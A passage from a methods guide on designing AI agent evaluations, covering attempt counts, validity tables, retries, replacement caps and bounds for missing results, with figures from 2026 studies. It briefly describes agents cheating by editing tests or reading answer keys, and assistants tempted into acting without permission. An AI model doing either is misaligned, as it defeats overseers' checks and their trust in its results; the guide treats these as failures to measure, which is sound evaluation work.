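valid attempts per task. With 100 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.10, that is 7 attempts for a difference of 5 points, 18 for 3 points and 157 for 1 point. An evaluator who can afford only five attempts learns from this, before spending anything, that the comparison will probably miss a 3-point difference.

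No single number of tasks or attempts suits every benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to find how many tasks were needed to decide reliably which agent was better. It took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld and 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

Many tasks don't help distinguish two similar models. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, wanted to detect small losses of accuracy in compressed versions of a model. They ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions and found that it was either always right or always wrong on nearly half of them. The remaining questions included more than 85% of the cases in which a compressed model's result differed from the original's. They are good for comparing versions, but the score on them doesn't measure accuracy on the whole benchmark.

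A task that looks impossible may be one that the model rarely solves. Nguyen's original agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight attempts, but an agent that solves a task 10% of the time still has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row.

### Rare successes and dangerous capabilities

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate after N attempts without a success:

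$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

| Valid attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For large N the bound is close to 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion of the fact that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. Doctors use such bounds for surgical complications that haven't happened yet.

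A serious objection to small fixed targets is that they can miss dangerous capabilities that work only occasionally. An evaluator who makes five attempts has a 59% chance of missing a capability that works once in ten tries, while someone misusing the model could keep trying.

The objection is right about N = 5, but the evaluator can still fix N beforehand by deciding which success rate would be alarming and choosing N to match. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the evaluator needs 29 attempts if the rate is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. Some developers already use a larger N for these tests. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one Anthropic report used pass@30, and a report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded out of 5 to 30, depending on the challenge's complexity.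 Even 30 failures in 30 attempts are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%.

Adding up attempts over many tasks doesn't remove the problem. Five failures on each of 100 tasks make 500 failures, which puts the average success rate below 0.6%. But the model could still solve one task 45% of the time and never solve the other 99. If the success rate on a single dangerous task matters, that task needs a large N of its own.

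For very rare events, no practical N is enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 responses is only slightly less likely to give 520 harmless responses in a row than one that misbehaves once in 2,000. Better methods of eliciting the behaviour can provide more evidence than extra attempts. In Kaur's illustration, one attempt with a method that succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would in the comparison above.

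Evaluators can also split a long task into stages and test each from a prepared starting point, so that an early failure doesn't hide what the model could do later. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the overall risk from such tests. The bounds can fail if the prepared starting points differ from the situations a model would reach by itself, if attempts share a hidden cause of failure, or if the agent improves from one attempt to the next.

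### Using a pilot without counting it

Most of these calculations need variances that the evaluator doesn't yet know. A pilot, a small trial before the main evaluation, can provide them. It also shows what an attempt costs and exposes faults in the set-up.

With three attempts per task, the within-task variance is easy to estimate. The estimate is the share of tasks with both successes and failures, divided by three. If 9 of 30 pilot tasks have mixed results, it is 0.30/3 = 0.10. To estimate the between-task variance, the evaluator takes the variance of the 30 task averages and subtracts a third of the within-task variance. This pilot uses 90 attempts, compared with 500 for a main evaluation of 100 tasks at N = 5.

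The evaluator then writes down N and starts counting from zero. Pilot attempts don't count, partly because the evaluator will often have repaired something since, so the pilot attempts tested a different set-up. Leaving them out also stops the evaluator from counting a pilot only if it happened to go well. Ideally the pilot uses tasks that won't appear in the main evaluation. If there are too few tasks for that, the evaluator runs the pilot tasks again from a fresh start.

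Pilot estimates are rough, so it is safer to choose a somewhat larger N than the pilot suggests. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ratio of within-task to between-task variance from two or three attempts on half of their problems. The typical ratio was 0.34, and the estimates differed from the value for the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average.

Early results are an even worse guide to which version of an agent is best. Nguyen made three rounds of changes to a coding agent and picked the best version in each round based on two attempts at each of 48 tasks. The chosen versions scored 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points higher than the original agent. On new tasks, with the target and the pass rule fixed beforehand, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none of the three passed. Including the early attempts in the final count would have inflated the result with those lucky leads.

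### Fixing a cheaper fallback

Attempts sometimes cost more than expected. The evaluator can write down a smaller target in advance, and the condition for using it, to avoid choosing a new target after seeing some of the results. The condition should depend on money or time, such as an average cost per attempt above a stated sum, and never on the scores. If the smaller target is used, it should apply to every model in the comparison.

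When the budget shrinks, it is usually better to reduce the attempts per task before dropping tasks. If the budget in the earlier example falls from 500 attempts to 200, two attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error of 4.5 points for tasks in general, while five attempts at each of 40 tasks give 6.5. If the claim concerns the original 100 tasks, dropping 60 of them would change the claim. Tests for rare dangerous successes are an exception, because a smaller N weakens the bound for every task.

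In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a Nepalese tourist district in which 100 language model agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. They planned to run each of five conditions with 30 seeds, a seed being the number that determines a simulation's random draws. Before seeing any comparison between conditions, they decided to use 15 seeds if a run cost more than projected. They obtained only nine. Midway through the project, they had moved to running a model on their own machines, and they accepted fewer seeds in exchange for simulations twice as long.

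Regmi and colleagues disclosed the change and adapted their analysis, comparing either conditions that shared a seed or people within the same run. But the small number of pairs limited what they could detect. With nine matched pairs, the smallest p-value their test could produce was 0.004. The comparison that removed the agents' memory had only six pairs, so its result could reach the 5% significance level only if all six pointed the same way. They detected no effect of memory on the economy and acknowledged that six seeds were too few to rule one out.

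## Deciding which attempts are valid

N is the target number of valid attempts, so the evaluator needs a rule for telling valid attempts from invalid ones. A validity table, written before the first attempt, is a convenient form for this rule.

### Writing a validity table

A validity table has one row for each event that could disturb or end an attempt, with two decisions beside it: whether the attempt counts, and whether the evaluator may replace it. Kadu and colleagues published such a table for their tests of office agents. In one test an agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the clinic's location changed after the agent had first seen it. In plain words, the table reads:

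| Event | Counted? | Replaced? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider rejects the request before the agent acts | No | Yes |
| An action causes a software error, or the application is unreadable | No | Yes |
| The grading program breaks down | No | Yes, once the team has repaired and rechecked it |
| The agent gets the wrong experimental condition | No | Yes |
| The planned change happens at the wrong moment | No | Yes |
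| The log records the change, but the database doesn't contain it | No | Yes |
| A notice appears on screen but never reaches the agent | No | Yes |
| The agent uses up its 48 actions without succeeding | Yes, as a failure | No |
| The agent never opens an available notice | Yes | No |
| The agent fails because of its own behaviour | Yes, as a failure | No |
| The agent succeeds | Yes | No |

The seven replaceable events are faults in the test, and the other four are things the agent did. Some of these are easy to confuse. An agent may book the wrong clinic because it never received a notice or because it ignored one, and the evaluator can tell which happened only from a record of what the software delivered. For each row, the evaluator should therefore decide which log entry will prove that the event happened, and check in the pilot that the software writes it.

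A final row for "anything else" is also worth adding, and the safest rule for it is to count the attempt. Without this row, the evaluator has to decide whether an attempt with an unexpected problem counts after seeing what happened. If a serious fault turns up that the table doesn't cover, the evaluator can add a dated row for it and apply that row to every attempt, including those already finished.

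Whether an attempt is valid can depend on what the evaluator wants to measure. In Kadu and colleagues' tests, the planned change happened only after the agent opened the page with the original information, so an agent that skipped the page never triggered it. The team replaced such attempts in the clinic test but counted them as failures in the insurance test, where agents approved claims. Replacing them measures how agents handle the change when it happens, while counting them as failures measures how often agents get the whole job right. Counting them is the safer choice because the agent's own behavior kept the change from happening.

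*Async-RBench*, which tests agents that delegate work to helper agents, sets general rules for which attempts are valid. Attempts that produce wrong results or exhaust their budgets are scored as usual. A rerun after an infrastructure fault must use the same task, model, mode, repetition number and configuration as the attempt it replaces. The main score measures how an agent reacts to a particular message from a helper, and an agent that ends its work before the message arrives scores zero. *Async-RBench* acknowledges that this does not distinguish stopping early from reacting badly, but not counting these attempts would let an agent avoid a difficult test by quitting.

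### Retries inside an attempt

An agent may send the model dozens of requests in one attempt. If the network drops one, the software usually sends it again and the agent carries on from the same point. This retry doesn't start a new attempt, because the environment and the agent's history are unchanged. Only new attempts count toward the absolute attempt limit.

Retry rules can affect results considerably. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding et al., 2026) tested whether personal assistants improve by keeping memories from earlier sessions. The agents it compared handled failed model calls differently. Hermes made up to three tries at a call, nanobot retried three times after waits of 1, 2 and 4 seconds, and Agent-Zero retried up to twice. The benchmark added no retries for ZeroClaw.

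Suppose an attempt needs 20 model calls and each call has a 1% chance of failing. Without retries, 18% of attempts will break down. If each call gets three tries and failures are independent, only about 0.002% will. Real outages last for a while, so the second figure is too optimistic. An evaluator comparing agents should still give them the same retry rule or report the difference.

A retry is harmless only when no complete reply came back. If the software resends a request because it couldn't use a complete reply, the model gets a second chance to answer within the same attempt. The policy should list the errors that allow a retry, such as a dropped connection or a busy server, and limit the number of retries.

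### Scoring a crash as zero

An evaluator can avoid most decisions about validity by counting every attempt, which also leaves no replacement rule to abuse. For example, Xue and colleagues scored episodes that timed out or crashed as zero and didn't rerun them.

Strict scoring counts crashed attempts as failures, so it measures the whole system, including the servers and the test machines. If a model succeeds in 50% of attempts on working equipment and 6% of attempts crash at random, strict scoring gives 47%, while replacing the crashed attempts gives 50%. The 47% figure is the better guide for a customer who will use the same service and try once, while the 50% figure is a better measure of the model itself. If the evaluator records how many attempts crashed, a reader can convert one figure into the other, because the strict score is the success rate among valid attempts multiplied by the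 share of attempts that were valid.

The strict figure is harder to interpret when models run on different services. Xue and colleagues found that an episode took 258 seconds on average with Kimi K2.6 and 27 with Claude Opus 4.6, and they attribute Kimi's slowness to delays in its provider's service. Hermes, the agent software in both cases, had a limit of 300 seconds, so some of Kimi's zeros may be due to those delays. Agent-Zero, which divides its work among several agents, got 1,200 seconds because too many of its runs would otherwise have ended before finishing a single task. That allowance is sensible, but it shows that strict scores still depend on the time limits the evaluator chooses.

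Replacing crashed attempts gives the right answer only if those attempts would, on average, have scored the same as the others.

### When a crash depends on what the model did

Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise bears directly on that assumption. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. In the strictest set-up, the system shut down a task's container the moment it used more than that. The engineers ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six set-ups, from this one to no limit at all:

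| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended resources | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | No significant change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

Tripling the limit prevented almost two-thirds of the crashes but hardly changed the score. According to the engineers, most attempts that crashed under the strictest limit would have failed anyway, because the agent was exploring and was never on the way to a correct solution.

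The flat score is weak evidence for this by itself. If half of the rescued attempts had succeeded, the score would have risen by only about 2 points, which is within the noise. The engineers also saw the pattern in the data from the crashed attempts, which is stronger evidence, though they don't give a count.

Beyond three times the recommended resources, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain all of the gain. The extra memory also let agents use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

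A crash that looks like an infrastructure error in the log can result from a model's choices. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some models began by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under tight memory limits, the container ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory, so whether the container ran out depended on the model's approach.

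If the evaluator replaced every crash caused by a resource-heavy approach, a model that usually chose that approach would keep getting new attempts until it chose a lighter one. Its score would reflect only the lighter attempts. Suppose 5.8% of attempts crash and the model succeeds in half of the rest. Its true success rate is 50% if the crashed attempts would have gone like the others, but 47.1% if they would all have failed. Replacing the crashed attempts gives a score of 50% in both cases.

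Whether a fault in the evaluator's own software affects a run can also depend on how the model uses that software. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that review and repair proposed code changes. Some of the agents' tools had no limit on output length, and one call returned 11.3 million characters. A session crashed if a result was too long for the model to read. When the software ran the session again, the agent sometimes finished normally without making the same call.

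The best remedy is to prevent crashes, so that there are fewer to judge. Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed memory and the shutdown threshold separately, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end an attempt. For Terminal-Bench, a threshold of three times the recommended resources removed most of the errors without making the test noticeably easier. Other benchmarks may need a different multiple. On SWE-bench, raising the memory to five times the baseline raised the score by only 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

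### Hard cases

For most events, it helps to ask whether the event would have happened whatever the model did. For a typical test of a coding agent, this leads to entries like these:

| Event | Counted? | Replaced? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the time limit | Yes, as a failure | Only if the log shows an outage as defined beforehand |
| The container exceeds its memory limit | Yes, as a failure | No |
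| The host machine fails while the container is within its limits | No | Yes |
| The model refuses the task | Yes, as a failure labelled "refusal" | No |
| The software can't read the model's output | Yes, as a failure | No |
| The agent uses up its actions, tokens or money | Yes, as a failure | No |
| The grading program crashes | Yes, after regrading | Only if regrading is impossible |
| The agent cheats | Yes, as a failure labelled "cheating" | No |
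| Anything else | Yes | No |

Timeouts are hard to classify because either a slow agent or a slow server can use up the time. A limit on actions or tokens is better as the main limit because server load doesn't affect it. *Async-RBench* allows the main agent 100 responses and also has a time limit of 2,400 seconds. If a time limit is necessary, the evaluator can use the pilot to find one that agents seldom reach. The evaluator should define an outage in a way that a program can check, such as five minutes without a reply from the model's server.

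Running out of memory counts as a failure because the memory limit is part of the task, as it would be on a real computer. This is fair only if the limit leaves some headroom and is the same for every model. An attempt does not count as a failure if the host machine fails because of someone else's job, since the model could not have prevented it.

A refusal is an answer, so in a test of usefulness it counts as a failure. In a test for dangerous abilities, a refusal shows that a safeguard worked, not that the model lacks the ability. Counting refusals as failures would make the model look less capable than it is, while replacing them until the model complied would hide the safeguard's effect. Labelling refusals separately avoids both problems. To measure what the model could do without its safeguards, an evaluator should add a separate condition, using a different prompt or a version of the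 model that doesn't refuse, with its own N attempts per cell. Sometimes the provider's filter blocks a request before the model sees it. Kadu and colleagues replace attempts that the provider rejects at the start, which suits a test of the model, but a test of the complete product should count them.

Malformed output is normally the model's own mistake. If the instructions ask for a particular format and the model gets it wrong, a user's software would also have failed. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues reran sessions that ended in parsing errors or server errors. Rerunning after parsing errors would erase some of the model's mistakes in a test of success, but it did less harm in their study because they were measuring how many tokens an agent uses. If a parser rejects output in the correct format, however, the fault is in the evaluator's software, and the evaluator should repair the parser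 and process all the saved outputs again.

An attempt should still count as valid if the agent runs out of actions, tokens or money, because the agent has had the chance the test was meant to give it. Many unsuccessful agents keep repeating themselves without making progress until the budget is gone, so replacing these attempts would remove one of the most common kinds of failure.

An attempt may still be valid when the grading program fails. Regrading the saved output is better than running the task again, because the model may produce a different output on the rerun. The repaired grader should process every attempt, including those that passed, since the fault may also have produced false successes.

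Some tests also use a language model to play a person. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) used one to answer questions from assistants that ran errands. They found that 11% of its decisions were wrong, and they excluded 32 runs in which a wrong answer had changed the grade. A drawback of this rule is that applying it requires looking at the grade. Excluding every run in which the simulated user broke its instructions would be more neutral, but with so many errors it would be expensive.

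An attempt in which the model cheats, for example by editing the tests or finding the answer key, should count as valid even though it provides little evidence about the skill under test. The cheating was the model's own behavior, and replacing the attempt would give it another try because it cheated. If the key was left in the agent's working folder by mistake, the evaluator should also remove it and repeat all attempts at that task, including those in which the agent didn't use it.

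Cheating detection can also go wrong. In Kadu and colleagues' early experiments, the software stopped and voided four attempts because the model had read files that the software hadn't yet given it. This rule wasn't in their validity table and was too broad. They later narrowed it so that trying and failing to read a file no longer made an attempt invalid.

### How wrongly excluded failures inflate a score

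Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, and the evaluator wrongly rules a fifth of its failures invalid. Of 100 attempts, 50 succeed and 50 fail, but 10 of the failures disappear. The reported rate is 50/90, or 55.6%. Replacing the ten attempts doesn't help, because the replacements go through the same faulty filter. In general, if the true success rate is *p* and the evaluator wrongly excludes a share *f* of failures, then

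$$\text{reported rate} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-f)} = \frac{p}{1 - f(1-p)}$$

| True success rate | Reported, if 5% of failures disappear | Reported, if 20% disappear | Reported, if 50% disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 31.1% | 34.9% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 51.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

If the true success rate is 50%, losing a fifth of the failures raises the measured rate by more than twice the 2.3 points gained by choosing the best of ten runs in the earlier example.

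A replacement cap alone does not remove this error, because it limits the number of replacements regardless of whether the voided attempts were real crashes or ordinary failures. In the example, the evaluator wrongly voids 10% of all attempts. With a target of five valid attempts and a cap of two replacements, 97% of cells will reach the target without exceeding the cap, and their average success rate will be 55.6%. Even a cap of zero wouldn't correct the score if the evaluator averaged the remaining valid attempts.

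The opposite error, voiding valid successes, lowers the score. If the true success rate is 50%, voiding a fifth of the successes gives a measured rate of 44.4%. An evaluator who hopes for a low score on a test of dangerous abilities might make this error by looking for reasons to distrust each success.

A validity rule that sounds reasonable can greatly change the result, as one of Kadu and colleagues' early experiments shows. Claude Sonnet 5 saw updated information before making its final decision and succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Under the registered rule, an attempt was valid only if the agent had opened a screenshot containing the information. In three of the four failures, the agent received the information as text but didn't open the screenshot. Enforcing the rule would have excluded those three, raising the result to 6 out of 7. A more literal reading would also have excluded the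 fourth failure, in which the agent never reached the final review, making the result 6 out of 6. The researchers never enforced the rule and disclosed that they had redefined it after seeing the results. As they point out, opening the screenshot was part of the agent's behaviour, so it shouldn't have determined whether an attempt was valid.

### When the direction of the bias is unknown

Excluding attempts can also distort a comparison, in a direction the evaluator may not be able to predict. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues studied whether agents use fewer tokens when reviewing better code. They measured code quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that a commercial program calculates. Some review sessions didn't finish normally, for instance because the agent got stuck in a loop and the software stopped it.

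In a pilot with 45 code changes, removing the sessions that had been cut short would have favoured the researchers' hypothesis. For one model, the estimated saving per CodeHealth point would have grown from about 8.5% to 10.4%. The researchers decided to keep unfinished review sessions in the main study, reasoning that an agent that gets stuck on difficult code still incurs the cost.

In the main study of 465 code changes, exclusion had the opposite effect. For the only model affected, removing 103 changes with unfinished review sessions reduced the estimated saving from 4.8% to 2.6% per point, which was no longer statistically significant. The excluded changes had poorer code, were larger and had typically used 2.6 times as many tokens. An evaluator who saw these figures before choosing the exclusion rule could have picked whichever rule supported their preferred conclusion about that model.

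The researchers had registered both the main rule and a second analysis without the unfinished sessions, so readers can see how much the results depend on that choice. They treated the repair stage less consistently, excluding 28 of 1,395 runs because the software had stopped a repair agent that wasn't making progress. Those runs were probably expensive, so leaving them out may understate the cost of difficult code.

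### Keeping the score out of the decision

The person or program that applies the validity table should see error codes, server logs and memory records, but not the grade. A program is preferable because it applies the same rule every time. A person who reads the transcript can often tell whether the agent succeeded, so it is better for people to decide only the cases the program can't settle, using an extract of the transcript that leaves out the final result.

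Successful attempts need the same checks as failures. Kadu and colleagues intended to decide validity first, but in their early experiments the software looked for success first and never checked successful attempts for faults. When they re-examined 53 successes, they found nine that at least one version of their delivery check would have voided. An earlier version of the software would also have voided 25 genuine failures in conditions that had no notice to deliver. Both errors favour a high score, because unchecked successes can't be excluded and voided failures don't count. Later corrections to the delivery check didn't change the verdicts on the successes, but the researchers don't treat this as a defence of looking for success first.

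When an evaluator finds a fault in one attempt, the next step is to search all the others for it. In *Async-RBench*, people checked a random sample of 405 runs, and their judgements matched the automatic grades on 96.6% of the scored items. Infrastructure failures caused all the disagreements. The researchers then searched every run of every model for the same kinds of fault, repaired the environment and reran all the affected attempts. They kept the failures that were the models' own.

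Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also discarded and repeated all 67 code changes for which they had collected any data with their defective tools, although only 28 clearly showed oversized outputs. Repeating only the sessions that crashed would have missed others that finished normally after receiving enormous outputs. One of these used 1.8 million input tokens, hundreds of times the normal amount, and nothing in its record marked it as faulty.

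A comparison between conditions should use an attempt only if the matching attempt in the other condition is also valid. Suppose two equally good agents each attempt 20 easy tasks, with a 90% success rate, and 20 hard ones, with a 10% success rate. Both should score 50%. If half of the second agent's hard attempts crash and the evaluator can't replace them, that agent's average rises to 63% because fewer hard tasks remain. Voiding the first agent's matching attempts gives both 63%, which overestimates success on all 40 tasks but makes the comparison fair. *Async-RBench* applies this rule to runs paired by task and repetition number. If server load or the time of day could affect results, it is better to void both runs in a pair as soon as one is affected and rerun them together.

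Evaluators can test the validity check by feeding it records with known faults. Kadu and colleagues gave an AI agent from another company their rules and some saved records, and it produced 39 corrupted records and 16 sound ones. Their software accepted 12 of the corrupted records as clean and rejected 3 of the sound ones. They dispute 19 of the expected answers, and a test with artificial faults doesn't measure how often the check misses real ones. It still found both kinds of error, which the team could then look for in its real data.

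A worst-case calculation shows whether the excluded runs could have changed a conclusion. Olieslagers and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the assistant Fo, ran 60 tasks designed to tempt assistants into acting without permission. Three runs of each task should give 180 runs per system, but they counted 172 for Fo and 174 for the best basic model. Fo committed violations in 10 of its runs, and the other model in 43. Even if all eight of Fo's missing runs had contained violations and none of the other model's six had, the rates would be 10% and 24%, so the excluded runs can't explain Fo's lead.

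## Limiting replacements and total attempts

Even with a good validity table, the people and programs applying it can void attempts that should have counted. Capping replacements limits how much these errors can change the score.

### What happens without a cap

Suppose a cell needs one valid attempt from a model that succeeds 30% of the time, and the evaluator finds a reason to call every failure invalid. If replacements are unlimited, the evaluator reruns the model until it succeeds, and every such cell shows a success rate of 100%.

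Suppose the evaluator may make at most R replacements and must score the last permitted attempt. The cell is scored as a failure only if all R + 1 attempts fail, so the average score is 1 − 0.7<sup>R+1</sup>. This is 51% with one replacement, 65.7% with two and 98% with ten, so a high cap is hardly better than no cap.

Requiring the evaluator to score the last attempt makes a large difference. If the evaluator could void it too and leave the cell out of the average, a cap of two replacements would remove 34.3% of the cells, and the reported score for every remaining cell would still be 100%. A cap therefore needs a rule for cells that run out of replacements.

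Abusing replacements inflates the score less when N is larger. With N = 5 and A = 7, the evaluator makes at most seven attempts per cell, which produce 2.1 successes on average if the true success rate is 30%. As long as the evaluator divides by five, the average score can't exceed 2.1/5, or 42%, whichever attempts they void. In general, the inflated score is on average at most A/N times the true one.

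When each configuration has only one counted attempt per task, a single decision about validity can determine its result on that task. In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) compared four ways of managing an agent's memory on four games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must discover the rules as they play. He counted one run per configuration and game, and warns that one of his estimates depends on a single run.

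### The case for unlimited replacement

If every fault is real and unrelated to how the attempt would have gone, unlimited replacement gives the right answer, and a cap only loses data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, comes close to unlimited replacement. It makes sure no errors remain before it publishes a score on its Benchmarking Hub, except in what it calls pathological cases.

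Replacing failed attempts is fairly safe when the software can recognise a fault, such as a rejected request, from an error code, but it is riskier with timeouts. When Epoch AI ran the same science questions through different companies' servers, a few responses hit the ten-minute time limit, and in rare cases a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens. An evaluator who kept replacing timeouts until none were left would favour the model's shorter answers.

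With a well-chosen cap, an honest evaluator loses few cells and has to look for the cause when faults are more common than expected.

### Choosing the replacement cap

The right cap depends on the invalid rate *v*, the share of attempts that faults will spoil. The pilot gives an estimate of *v*. If 9 of 90 pilot attempts were invalid, *v* is about 10%. If none were, the 95% upper bound on *v* is 3.3%.

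To find the chance of completing a cell, imagine that the evaluator makes all N + R attempts even after reaching the target. If at most R of them are invalid, at least N are valid, so the cell would have been complete by then. If more than R are invalid, it would not. Stopping early saves attempts but doesn't change which of these happens. If faults are independent, the number of invalid attempts follows the binomial distribution, and

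$$P(\text{complete}) = \sum_{i=0}^{R} \binom{N+R}{i} v^i (1-v)^{N+R-i}$$

With N = 5, R = 2 and *v* = 10%, there are seven attempts. The chance of no invalid attempts is 47.8%, of exactly one 37.2%, and of exactly two 12.4%. Together that makes 97.4%. Other caps give:

| Replacement cap (N = 5) | *v* = 5% | *v* = 10% | *v* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 59.0% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 96.7% | 88.6% | 42.0% |
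| 2 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| 3 | 99.96% | 99.5% | 80.6% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 90.1% |

A cap of two is enough for most purposes if the invalid rate is 10% or less. At 30%, the evaluator would need a cap of seven to complete 99% of cells. Repairing the equipment is a better plan, since faults that frequent are probably related to the tasks.

A large evaluation can still have incomplete cells even when each cell is very likely to be completed. With 100 cells and a cap of two replacements per cell, the evaluator should expect 2.6 incomplete cells at an invalid rate of 10%, and has a 7% chance of completing all of them. At an invalid rate of 5%, that chance is 69%. Planning for incomplete cells is therefore more sensible than raising the cap until they disappear.

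The formula underestimates losses when faults come in clusters. Suppose the invalid rate is 10% because the server is down 10% of the time, and the evaluator runs all of a cell's attempts and replacements within a few minutes. About 10% of cells will then lose every attempt, whatever the cap. The remedy is to spread a cell's attempts over time and to delay replacements until the server has answered a few test requests unrelated to the tasks.

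A cap per cell can also miss a problem that affects the whole evaluation. With a cap of two, a hundred cells could use 200 replacements without any cell exceeding its cap. Kadu and colleagues' second cap, of six replacements per block of their study, guards against this.

### Why the total needs its own limit

Some policies allow one replacement for each planned attempt instead of a fixed number per cell. With five planned attempts, this allows up to ten launches. At an invalid rate of 10%, adding an absolute limit of seven launches lowers the chance of completing the cell only slightly, from 95.1% to 94.5%. Allowing two replacements anywhere in the cell raises the chance to 97.4%, because they can also cover a planned attempt whose first replacement is also invalid.

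Even when A equals N + R, the absolute limit matters because people may count replacements differently. An evaluator who stops an attempt after a minute because the settings look wrong may not count it as an attempt. Someone who restarts a batch of 50 attempts may treat the second batch as the real one and count replacements from zero. In both cases, the evaluator has seen some of the model's work and then run the model again. Every launch counts toward the absolute limit, including stopped attempts and restarted batches.

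Attempts that the evaluator voids later still count toward the limit. Suppose a cell reached five valid attempts in six launches, and a check a week later finds that two of the five ran with a broken tool. Only one launch is left, so the cell will end with at most four valid attempts. This is inconvenient, but the limit should still apply, because by the time of a late check the evaluator knows the results and is most tempted to void the bad ones.

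The limit also fixes the maximum number of attempts the evaluator could have to pay for. For a hundred cells with A = 7, that maximum is 700. With R = 2 and an invalid rate of 10%, the evaluator will use about 552 attempts on average.

### What to do at the limit

When a cell reaches its cap or its absolute limit, the evaluator stops, marks the cell as incomplete, and reports its valid attempts. The evaluator should also calculate the result twice, first counting all the missing attempts as failures and then counting them all as successes, to show how much they could change it.

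Suppose a cell has used all seven attempts. Three were invalid, and three of the four valid ones succeeded, so the success rate among valid attempts is 75%. With the missing fifth valid attempt, the rate would have been 60% if it failed or 80% if it succeeded.

The same calculation can show how much decisions about validity could have affected the score, even in a complete cell. For example, a cell with four successes in five valid attempts scores 80%. If two other attempts were replaced and their outcomes are treated as unknown, the score could range from 4/7 (57%) to 6/7 (86%). Readers who distrust the evaluator's reasons for voiding those two attempts can use this range instead of the single score.

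These bounds account only for the missing results, not for chance variation in the attempts that counted, so they are not confidence intervals. For four successes in five attempts with nothing missing, the Wilson interval, a common 95% confidence interval, runs from 38% to 96%.

For a whole benchmark, the bounds are usually narrow. If 3 of 100 cells each lack one of five attempts, the average score can move by only 0.6 percentage points. For a measure such as pass@5, one missing attempt matters only if all four valid ones failed, because one success is enough to pass. Decisions based on a test for dangerous abilities should use the upper bound.

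A missing measurement other than success can also be bounded if it has a largest possible value. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, plan a study of how the language of a question affects a model's accuracy, speed and energy use. If a time measurement is missing, they will let it take any value from zero to the time limit and judge the claim by the largest p-value that any of these values could produce.

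### Why incomplete tasks should stay in the denominator

Dropping the tasks that the evaluator couldn't run properly and averaging over the rest tends to raise the score, because the tasks that break test equipment are often long and complicated, and models fail such tasks more often. This happened in the earlier example of the agent that lost half of its hard attempts.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini in 2025, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 334 of the 477, its score would be 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the 23 omitted problems it solved. The two models could be compared fairly with each other because both ran on the same 477 problems, but their scores weren't directly comparable with a competitor's score on all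 500.

Dropping a task from every condition is therefore better than dropping it only where it failed, and the bounds can show whether the omission affects the conclusion. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) tested whether coding agents become more reliable when their software inserts short instructions at risky moments. It left out 2 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 from every condition because the agent wouldn't install in their containers. The instructions raised the strongest model's successes from 131 to 140 out of 174 attempts, a gain of 5.2 percentage points. Including the four missing attempts in each condition would put the gain between 2.8 and 7.3 points, whatever their outcomes, so the omission can't explain the gain.

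### Replacement rules in published studies

Five recent studies, including Zhu and Wang's and Agarwal and Jain's, handled replacements in different ways. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) studied whether automatically improved prompts make models more accurate. *ThunderSync* compares methods of training agents. In *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), Ren, Shen and colleagues asked 15 models to raise the income shown on a pay stub.

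| Study | Which attempts it replaces | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Wang | One replacement, only for a fault that is independent of the language and occurs before the request is checked | No second replacement |
| Xu and Chen, fourth study | Any request that fails for a technical reason; the run stops and sends the identical request again | Not needed, as the run logged no stops |
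| Agarwal and Jain | Attempts that ended before the model had a fair chance; the first fair result in time order counts | A repeated connection failure on one task counted as a failure |
| *ThunderSync* | Attempts spoiled by infrastructure, with the same task, model version and random seed | The evaluation stays incomplete |
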